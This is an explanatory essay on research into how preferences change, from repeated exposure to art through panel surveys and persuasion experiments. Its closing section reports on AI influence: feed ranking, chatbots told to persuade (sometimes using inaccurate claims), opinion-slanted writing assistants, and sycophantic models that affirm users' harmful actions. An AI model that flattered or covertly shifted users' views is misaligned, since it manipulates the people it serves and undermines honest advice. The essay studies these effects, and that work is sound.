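Cutting (2003) tested the effect of repeated exposure on preferences for real art. He took 66 pairs of Impressionist paintings, matched by artist, style and subject, and counted how often each one appeared in the books of Cornell University's libraries. Adults generally preferred the more widely reproduced painting in a pair, even in a group that recognised fewer than 3% of the images. Children showed no such preference. This could be because they had seen fewer reproductions, or because widely reproduced paintings are better in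 ways that children don't notice.

To separate the effect of familiarity from that of quality, Cutting showed paintings to a psychology class for about two seconds each, without comment, over 21 lectures. The less-reproduced painting in each of 51 pairs appeared four times and the more-reproduced one once. When 116 students later chose between them, they picked the more-reproduced painting 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. Students had last seen the paintings at least 12 days before the test. Cutting did not randomly assign students to the two classes, which were two years apart, but a difference between the classes probably does not explain a shift that appeared in 41 of the pairs.

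Exposure can also make people like a painting less. In *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) repeatedly showed students works by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, whose paintings many critics despise. Students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more. Their liking for Millais did not fall, and the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that it rose.

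Meskin and colleagues conclude that people respond to quality as they look longer. Their result is compatible with Cutting's, since all of his paintings were by accomplished artists. But the two painters they compared differ in more than quality, and students could have tired of Kinkade's colours or subjects. Their plans for follow-up experiments were less sound. They considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art, but decided against it because they had started to like the paintings. Excluding paintings for this reason would bias the results towards finding that people don't come to like bad art with exposure.

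Repetition explained only about 1% of the variation in the twins' picture ratings, but exposure could still have a substantial effect on taste. The twins saw the repeated images only twice, in one test, and the effect of the second viewing was measured against much larger differences between pictures and between people. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rise of 0.3 points from the first viewing to the second would account for 1% of the variance. The figure also leaves out decades of earlier exposure. If one twin grew up to work in a gallery, the effect on her taste would count as a difference between raters, not as an effect of repetition.

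### Other people's choices

Popularity also affects what people choose. In the Music Lab experiment, reported in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited 14,341 people to a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

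Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs rose to the top in different worlds. The songs that visitors chose most often without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and those they chose least often rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank.

The eight groups were alike at the start, so differences in taste can't explain why different songs became hits in different groups. The experiment doesn't show that visitors came to enjoy the popular songs more, since they may only have tried songs with high download counts first. Even so, a system that learned from one group's downloads would mistake the effects of chance early downloads for that group's taste in music.

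### A preference that some listeners lack

Western listeners generally prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones, and some researchers have thought this preference is innate. Josh McDermott and colleagues tested this idea in 2016 with the Tsimane', a people in the Bolivian Amazon who had little contact with Western music and whose own music traditionally has no harmony. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. Bolivians in a town and a city preferred the consonant chords, and Americans preferred them more strongly.

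The Tsimane' could tell the chords apart and disliked rough, buzzing sounds, as the Americans did, so they understood the task and had preferences about sound. The groups differed in more than the music they had heard, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than an experiment, but exposure to Western harmony is the most plausible explanation.

A twin study in the United States would probably miss this influence, because nearly everyone there hears Western harmony from infancy.

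## How far experience and persuasion change preferences

The malleability of a preference is how far it would move under a specified intervention, such as an advertisement, a year abroad or a conversation. An estimate of malleability needs to include both the size of the change and how long it lasts, for example that support rose by six points but had returned to its original level two months later.

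Researchers mostly observe people's answers, which can change for different reasons. Suppose Sam has supported a wind farm near his village but tells a visiting campaigner that he opposes it. He may just be being polite, in which case only his answer has changed. Or the campaigner may have told him that the turbines will stand next to the school. His preference about the wind farm has then changed because a belief did, but he still wants the same things for the village and would support the wind farm again if he learned that the campaigner was wrong. Or he may have come to care more about the view from his window than about emissions, in which case correcting the facts would not restore his support.

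### Settled positions and lasting updates

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied how often adults change in lasting ways. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey that the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models of how people change. In the active updating model, an experience moves a person to a new position, and she stays there until something else moves her. In the settled dispositions model, she formed her position before the survey began, and events can move her answers away from it only temporarily.

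Suppose a woman rates her support for public health spending at 2 out of 7 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. If she has updated, the best guess for 2010 is 6, and the earlier answer no longer matters. If she has a settled position, both answers are equally good clues to it, so the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey let the data choose between these guesses:

predicted third answer = a + b × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

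A weight w of 0.5 on the second answer fits a settled position, and a weight closer to 1 means that at least some people made lasting changes. b measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and a is a constant. For most questions, w was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 questions showed no evidence of updating.

One survey question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first two rounds. If all of those switches were temporary or mistaken, about half of the switchers (129) would have repeated their second answer in the third round, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The number who changed for good is probably nearer 37, still under 2% of the sample, because all of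 them would repeat their new answer, along with about half of the other 220 switchers.

Some questions showed more updating. Changes in how often people went to church or bars tended to last, perhaps because people make friends there who keep the habit going. For some questions, updating also depended on age. There was evidence that people updated whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, but only up to the age of 30.

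Someone counts as "settled" here if their answers vary around the same average, even if they jump between 2 and 6 for years. The method also can't distinguish measurement error from real but short-lived changes of mind.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with a different statistical method. They analysed each of the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

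Four years is a short time, though. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Lersch used panels that ran for up to 36 years. In the best-fitting model for 297 of 428 questions, each person drifted steadily in their own direction. The drift was slow, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that researchers should measure how much adults change instead of asking whether they do. They took 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, set aside noise and passing moods, and divided the remaining variance between differences that already existed between people when the survey began and changes during it. Change accounted for 9% of this variance for the median question and never more than 26%. Because variance is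 based on squared distances, even 9% means that a person's answers typically differed from their own midpoint by about a third as much as people differed from the average.

On more than 80% of the questions in the American data, change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among other people. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views rather than make them more open to new information.

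These surveys cover only the influences that people happened to meet, so measuring the effect of any other takes an experiment.

### A month of CNN

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. The participants watched an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. Broockman and Kalla randomly chose about 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to switch to CNN, Fox's more liberal rival, for nearly four weeks in September 2020. This group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and weekly quizzes on the programmes checked that they were watching.

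Compared with the others, the paid viewers became more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Donald Trump, then president. They were also less likely to believe that activists would shoot more police if Joe Biden won the election. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports effects of six to seven points and no shift in party identification. Attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly moved either.

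Much of this was a change in beliefs. Fox had reported little about how COVID infections in the United States compared with those in other countries, so CNN gave its new viewers information they didn't have. That information could have lowered their opinion of Trump even if they still wanted the same things from a president. Support for voting by mail is a policy preference, but it too may have changed because the viewers became less worried about fraud.

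Two months later, according to Lempinen, their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. Yale Alumni Magazine calls the later data inconclusive, which is safer because a study of this size could easily miss a small remaining effect.

Most of these people had returned to Fox, so the fading could reflect either a return to a settled position or renewed persuasion by Fox's coverage. Broockman and Kalla's argument that partisan coverage constantly "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs favors the second explanation. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow viewers who stopped watching both channels. If Broockman and Kalla are right, some of the stability in people's politics comes from their viewing habits and could disappear if those habits changed.

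### Conversations on the doorstep and in class

Some persuasion lasts longer, such as deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and both people tell stories from their own lives. In a Miami test that Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016, canvassers spent about ten minutes talking with some voters about transgender people and asked these voters to recall being judged for being different. Other voters had a conversation about recycling. Those who had talked about transgender people felt more warmly towards them than the recycling group did, and still did three months later. The follow-up surveys didn't mention the canvassing, so politeness towards the canvasser is an unlikely explanation.

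In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments with 6,869 voters in total. In one, conversations about unauthorised immigrants had no effect when canvassers used arguments alone. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters, hostile attitudes fell by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past about 3% of it, and stayed lower for at least four months. This small effect may have lasted because these voters weren't getting 14 hours a week of the opposite message.

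Arguments may have more effect in a classroom. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students in California into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video with footage from factory farms. The other had a reading, a discussion and an optional video on charitable giving. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on what students ate, while his co-authors expected them to buy less meat.

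About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Students might say this to please a teacher, even in an anonymous questionnaire, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. After the class, the share fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

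Students also received $10 restaurant vouchers, and the two groups used them to buy vegetarian food equally often, 10% of the time. But few students used the vouchers, and the result is statistically compatible with a difference of about six points. A bigger worry is that students were assigned to the groups only partly at random. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. Nina Strohminger, an outside researcher quoted by Scientific American, wanted the effect to be real but couldn't rule out an unknown confounding variable.

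*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) found a similar effect with another 730 students, so the earlier result is less likely to be a fluke. The cause is still unclear. Schwitzgebel suspects that meeting vegetarians mattered most and rational argument least, but his co-authors give rational argument more credit.

Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat purchases in the original study showed no sign of recovering over two months. But most students had their class in November or on 1 December, and the receipts stop on 29 December, so there is no evidence of what most of them bought the following term.

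The classes on charity did not have comparable success. Afterwards, those students were less inclined to avoid spending large sums on luxuries than the students who had discussed meat. Perhaps they resented the argument or realised how much they would have to give up. The same teaching format can therefore change one moral preference as intended and fail with another.

### Schooling and authoritarian attitudes

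People with more education tend to have less authoritarian attitudes, but the genes or the home that kept them in education might also have made them less authoritarian. Researchers can't randomly assign people to university, but they can compare twins who got different amounts of education. Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,264 Norwegian twins in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*.

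Identical twins raised together share their genes and childhood home, so neither can explain why a twin with a master's degree is less authoritarian than one who left school at 18. Suppose that in the general population, people with a master's degree score 8 points lower on authoritarianism than people who left school at 18, but that the gap within identical pairs is only 2 points. Three quarters of the original gap would then come from things that twins share, and at most a quarter from education itself.

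Those figures are invented, but the real result is similar. PsyPost's *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs* reports that genes and childhood environment largely explain the link between education and authoritarian beliefs, although education still plays a role.

The remaining gap may not all be due to education. If Siri fell ill at 17, the illness could have both ended her schooling and made her warier of strangers. Or she may already have been the more authoritarian twin and disliked the idea of university for that reason. Still, the result suggests that education is one experience behind the kind of change attributed to people's surroundings in the Danish twin panel.

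### When a whole country changes its mind

These effects look tiny next to some changes in public opinion. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Support for same-sex marriage grew faster. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise such marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023.

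The average opinion in a population can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 adults support same-sex marriage. Over 20 years, 25 opponents die and 25 young supporters come of age, so support rises to 55 through generational replacement. Polls would show the same rise if 25 opponents had instead changed their minds, which is called conversion. But a system that had recorded everyone's views at the start would still be right about all the surviving residents after replacement, while conversion would make it wrong about 25 of them.

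Generational replacement is too slow to explain by itself the rise in American support for same-sex marriage, which Gallup measured at 40% in 2009 and 55% in 2014. Only about a tenth of the adult population is new after five years, so replacement would have added only about 10 points even if everyone who died had been an opponent and every new adult was a supporter. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the change from 1988 to 2010 and attributed most of it to people changing their minds.

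In the panel data Kiley and Vaisey studied, people's answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when Barack Obama and other political leaders were declaring their support for same-sex marriage.

Views on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal, but that question showed only weak updating, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that replacement was the main cause. This inference is shaky because if support had risen by the same amount among everyone, the constant a in their formula would have absorbed the rise, and w would have stayed at 0.5. Using a later method, they did find lasting change on marijuana in at least one of the three panels.

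Support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 1.6 points a year, which is less than some opinions shifted when Fox viewers were paid to watch CNN for a month. But the rise lasted, while the effects of watching CNN faded after the viewers went back to Fox. Voters whose party leaders, favourite programmes and friends had all come to support same-sex marriage no longer had their earlier surroundings to return to. Small effects in short experiments are therefore poor evidence that a preference would stay the same under an influence that lasts for years.

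### Do heritable attitudes resist influence?

In 1993, the psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed that more heritable attitudes tend to be more resistant to pressure, although heritability doesn't imply such resistance. He took heritability estimates from a survey of British twins and tested whether other people held the more heritable attitudes more firmly.

Schwab (2014) summarises Tesser's findings in *Social influence constrained by the heritability of attitudes*. People answered questions about the more heritable attitudes faster, and they liked a stranger better if the stranger agreed with them on those attitudes. When Tesser gave them false information about what other participants thought, they moved less towards the supposed majority on the more heritable attitudes. Tesser, Whitaker and colleagues later had 34 people write essays against their own views, and the more heritable attitudes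 again changed less (*Attitude heritability, attitude change and physiological responsivity*, 1998).

Tesser and Crelia (1994), in *Attitude Heritability and Attitude Reinforcement*, suggest that this resistance arises because people build social niches that protect the attitudes rooted in their biological predispositions. A man with a low tolerance for disorder might pick friends who share his views on crime, and those friends would help keep his views in place. If so, the resistance depends partly on his friends, and it could weaken if he moved somewhere with nobody like him.

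Martin Bourgeois extended the idea to groups in 2002. After small groups discussed an issue, members' opinions converged less if the attitude was more heritable. Students living on the same floor of a residence also tended to share opinions by the end of the year, but less so for more heritable attitudes.

Schwab then tried to replicate the experiment with different attitudes and newer heritability estimates. He put 96 students into groups of three. Each group spent six minutes on a topic where attitudes are highly heritable (the death penalty, open-door immigration, abortion or voluntary euthanasia) and six on one where they are less heritable (castration for sex crimes or easy access to birth control). The students rated their attitudes from −3 to 3 before and after.

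| | More heritable topics | Less heritable topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a student's rating | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Spread of opinion within groups afterwards, compared with before | 102% | 70% |

The difference in individual change is about a fifth of a standard deviation and wasn't statistically significant. Schwab reports a p-value of 0.08, which fits a one-tailed test, one that tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.15. The result for groups is stronger, but it leaves out eight of the 32 groups, five whose members had agreed completely beforehand and three with extreme scores. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show whether heritable attitudes resist influence over longer periods.

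Schwab's heritability estimates came from *The heritability of attitudes* (Olson and colleagues, 2001). The study asked 195 pairs of identical twins and 141 pairs of fraternal twins in Canada about 30 subjects. Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions* lists attitudes toward reading books, unrestricted abortion and the death penalty for murder among the most heritable. Olson and colleagues also found some evidence that people held the more heritable attitudes more strongly. According to Schwab, heritability accounted for 25% of the variance in attitude strength and importance.

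In 2012, Mark Brandt and Geoffrey Wetherell found that people are also more likely to treat heritable attitudes as matters of right and wrong. This fits Tesser's idea, because people tend to defend their moral convictions. But Brandt and Wetherell studied conviction at a single point in time, which is weaker evidence about resistance to change than an experiment that tries to change someone's mind.

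Several small studies using different methods have found the same pattern, so it is probably not due to chance. It is much less certain that genetic influence causes it. Measurement error alone could produce part of the pattern, because it makes an attitude look both less heritable and more changeable. But random error would not make the members of a group converge, so it can't explain Schwab's strongest result.

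Familiarity could account for the result. Most American students have heard people argue about abortion and the death penalty for years, but few have thought much about castration for sex crimes. Familiarity may make an attitude more heritable, as political knowledge seems to, and someone who has thought about an issue for years has already heard most of what the others in her group will tell her. Schwab similarly suggests that genes may influence attitudes more as people repeatedly evaluate the same thing. The experiment included only two less heritable topics, so anything else unusual about those two could also account for the result.

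The ranking of attitudes by heritability also differs from one sample to another. Unrestricted abortion was among the most heritable attitudes in the Canadian sample, but "abortion" was less heritable than average in the Virginia survey. Immigration counted as highly heritable in Schwab's experiment, but was hardly heritable in the Australian survey. A designer who used heritability to identify "resistant" attitudes would therefore choose different ones depending on the sample.

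This evidence doesn't justify treating the more heritable attitudes as a safer target for value learning. Even in Schwab's data, those attitudes changed 78% as much as the others after six minutes of conversation among strangers. And if strength or familiarity makes an attitude resistant to change, a company could ask its users how important an issue is to them and how long they have thought about it. It would learn more about each user from those answers than from an average in a Canadian twin survey.

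## Preference change caused by AI systems

Television channels, canvassers and friends can all change what people want. AI systems can now do so in some of the same ways, by selecting what people see, arguing with them and helping them put opinions into words.

### Ranking what people see

A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts that a social media user sees, while a chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts the user follows. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them less active, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

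These users had already spent years on algorithmic feeds, though. If the algorithm had changed their views early on and the change had lasted, switching it off would not reveal that change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

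The table gives the effects in percentage points, except in the last row.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
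| All attitudes to policies and current news, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.02 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change in either direction.

Only part of this is clearly a change in preferences. Putting immigration ahead of other issues comes closest, though people may have done so because their feeds made immigration look like a bigger problem. Views on the Trump investigations depend heavily on people's factual beliefs about them.

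This could have happened without X trying to persuade anyone. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. They were also somewhat more likely to be conservative (17% against 15%) and much less likely to come from news organisations (11% against 27%).

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. Among users who let the researchers record their feeds, those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had a higher share of conservative posts in their chronological feed too, by nine percentage points. A system that treated those follows as evidence of the user's own taste would partly be measuring its own effect.

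But nobody in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had not, and the first group was older and better educated. Reweighting the data to make the groups alike on such traits didn't remove the difference in results, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also react differently to what they read. A simple reversal is still unlikely. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the last row should show about −0.12, and the estimate of 0.02 is too precise to be consistent with that.

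In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of one kind of post in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, instead of replacing the whole algorithm. They moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up for some people and down for others. According to Northeastern University, they removed no posts, and users could not notice the reranking. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the opposing party cooled by about two points in people who saw more of these posts and warmed by about two in people who saw fewer.

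The experiment changed a feeling about other people, which is neither a factual belief nor a policy preference, and ten days is too short to show whether the change would last. It still shows why a null result for a whole algorithm can mislead. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts, some entertainment and some strangers' opinions, and adds news, so effects in opposite directions could cancel out.

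Quitting a platform removes all its content, including posts from accounts the algorithm once recommended. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, quitting reduced reported votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. A company that wants to know how its feed affects people would therefore learn little from switching the feed off for existing users, and would need to study people who have not used it yet.

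### Talking with a chatbot

Researchers who study persuasion by chatbots usually tell the chatbot to persuade. In the largest experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

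A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about nine points, both compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then varied the chatbot to see what made it more persuasive.

| Change | Additional shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
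| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model trained on persuasion, for open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same, for models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The reward model in the table is much like an ordinary chatbot's, except that it predicts how far a reply will change the person's opinion rather than how much people will like it. At each turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

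A routine update can also make a model considerably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were the same size and OpenAI had changed only the later stages of training. The researchers had instructed both versions to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show that either would try to change users' opinions unprompted.

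Storytelling and deep canvassing, which had worked for human canvassers, did not make the chatbots more persuasive. Chatbots told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Providing information did help, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. Its claims were also less accurate under that instruction, at 62% compared with 78% under others. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

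This suggests that the chatbots mostly changed people's beliefs, which then changed their views on the policies, just as Sam's view of the wind farm would change if he heard that the turbines were going up next to the school. If a chatbot uses a false figure to persuade someone to support a policy, a system that records the new preference is recording one based on that false figure.

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the effect started at about nine points, three to four points were left. Politeness or a passing mood is therefore unlikely to fully explain the first answers.

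People's opinions of candidates moved less. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (described in Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The 2,306 participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed the candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes.

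The same team found shifts of at least ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had heard a great deal about Trump and far less about psychedelics, which probably explains much of the difference.

Vargiu and Nai compare the shift of two to three points with the effect of political advertising, which they think changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The units differ, however. A Trump voter who moves four points, from 10 to 14, on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

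In Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The tailoring result roughly agrees with the 0.4 points in the table. The two studies conflict on conversation, but a study without a very large sample could easily miss an advantage of about three points.

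People also discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. Those misconceptions were factual beliefs, but people who distrust a chatbot would presumably discount its views on policy as well.

### Suggesting what to write

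A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's opinion affected the posts, which could simply mean that people accept convenient sentences. But the writers' survey answers also shifted in the same direction, even though they took the survey afterwards without the assistant.

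Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), and attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A few autocomplete suggestions would then have about as much effect as nine minutes of deliberate argument, although shifts on such different scales are only loosely comparable.

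The effect was similar across topics and political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Attitudes toward the death penalty were among the more heritable in the Canadian twin study, so the similarity across topics is further reason not to expect heritable attitudes to resist an AI system's influence.

Suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Warnings may fail because people have no outside speaker to distrust. A man who has just typed three sentences against the death penalty, two of them suggested by the software, will remember making the case himself. Digital Watch attributes this explanation to the researchers.

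It is also unclear whether participants' preferences changed. After writing a post that leans one way, people may give matching survey answers simply to seem consistent. Both teams asked for opinions right after the writing task. A second survey some weeks later, with no reminder of the post, would help distinguish a changed preference from a wish to seem consistent.

An assistant can help people write about politics without changing their views. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people in divisive online conversations an assistant that suggested how to phrase their messages. Their partners thought the conversations were better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but policy positions did not change. The danger seems to come from suggestions that favor one side rather than from accepting help at all.

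### Agreeing with the user

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to spot than a slant because the chatbot promotes the user's own opinion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions, some of which involved deception or broke the law, 49% more often than human advisers did. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, these models would approve of about 60.

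In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants were more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict, and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, after a single exchange with a sycophantic model. In one of the designs, described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people read about a dispute, saw a response from either a flattering model or one told to be critical but polite, and then answered as if they were the person in the story. The gap between the two groups may overstate the effect of flattery alone, because part of it could come from criticism making people humbler.

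Being sure you were right is a belief, whereas willingness to apologise is closer to a preference. However, participants only reported their willingness, and the quarrel in this design was someone else's. Because there was only one exchange, the design also can't measure how long the effect lasts.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation increased people's enjoyment without changing their opinions.

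A pollster who tracked only averages and rankings could miss this kind of change, as in the carbon tax example, where the two ends moved apart. Users may not notice it either, since they rated agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who treats each agreeable answer as new evidence will grow more certain without learning anything, because the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view.

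People in the experiments on personal conflicts also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. A company that relied on users' ratings to check for this kind of influence would therefore probably miss it.

### What a month can't show about years

No experiment has followed people through years with an assistant that remembers them. The closest evidence on repeated contact comes from much shorter tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI system's answer each time. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with the system also made their own judgements more biased. The task measured perception rather than preference, but it shows that people can pick up a bias from an AI system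 without being given any argument for it.

The effect of a hundred persuasive conversations can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of one. Suppose a person has one such conversation a month, always in the same direction, and each adds nine points at first. After a month, 40% of that remains. The cumulative effect depends on how much lasts beyond that, which the month-long follow-ups did not measure.

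If each 9-point shift keeps losing 60% of its remaining size every month, the total from monthly conversations approaches 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points. If each shift instead falls to 3.6 points after a month and stays there, the total after 12 conversations is 11 × 3.6 + 9, or nearly 49 points. The one-month follow-up is consistent with both patterns. Both totals are probably too high, since later conversations repeat much of what earlier ones covered and people near the end of a scale have little room left to move.

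The follow-ups also measured what remains after the influence stops. The Fox News viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN drifted back toward their earlier views once they returned to their old channel, but a person who uses an assistant every day remains exposed to it. If the assistant keeps reinforcing the same opinions, the initial nine points would be a better guide to its effect than the remaining three or four. But she might also get used to its manner and start to ignore it.

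Personalisation added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but it used only a person's initial rating, the reasons she gave for it and nine facts such as her age and party. An assistant with five years of her messages would have a record of which arguments had worked on her before. That may also matter little, but the experiments didn't test it.

A longer experiment would help, but it would have its own problems. People who dislike their assistant would drop out, companies would replace the model halfway through, and the control group would use chatbots elsewhere. Participants would also talk to their friends, so some of the influence would reach people who were meant to be unexposed. Once nearly everybody uses similar assistants, researchers will have trouble finding unexposed people to study, as they do with Western harmony, since almost no American has grown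 up without it.

### One system, many users

A shift in support too small for anyone to notice can decide a vote. In a referendum with ten million voters, support for the proposal might follow a bell curve centered on 50 on a 0 to 100 scale, with a standard deviation of 25. If everyone above 50 votes yes and everyone below 50 votes no, the result is a tie. If every voter's support then rises by one point, those who were between 49 and 50 switch to yes. They make up about 1.6% of voters, or 160,000 people, so the proposal wins by 320,000 votes.

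The result depends on everyone moving in the same direction. Suppose each AI system randomly pushes all its users either one point up or one point down. With n equally popular systems, some of the pushes cancel, and the average across all users typically moves by 1/√n points.

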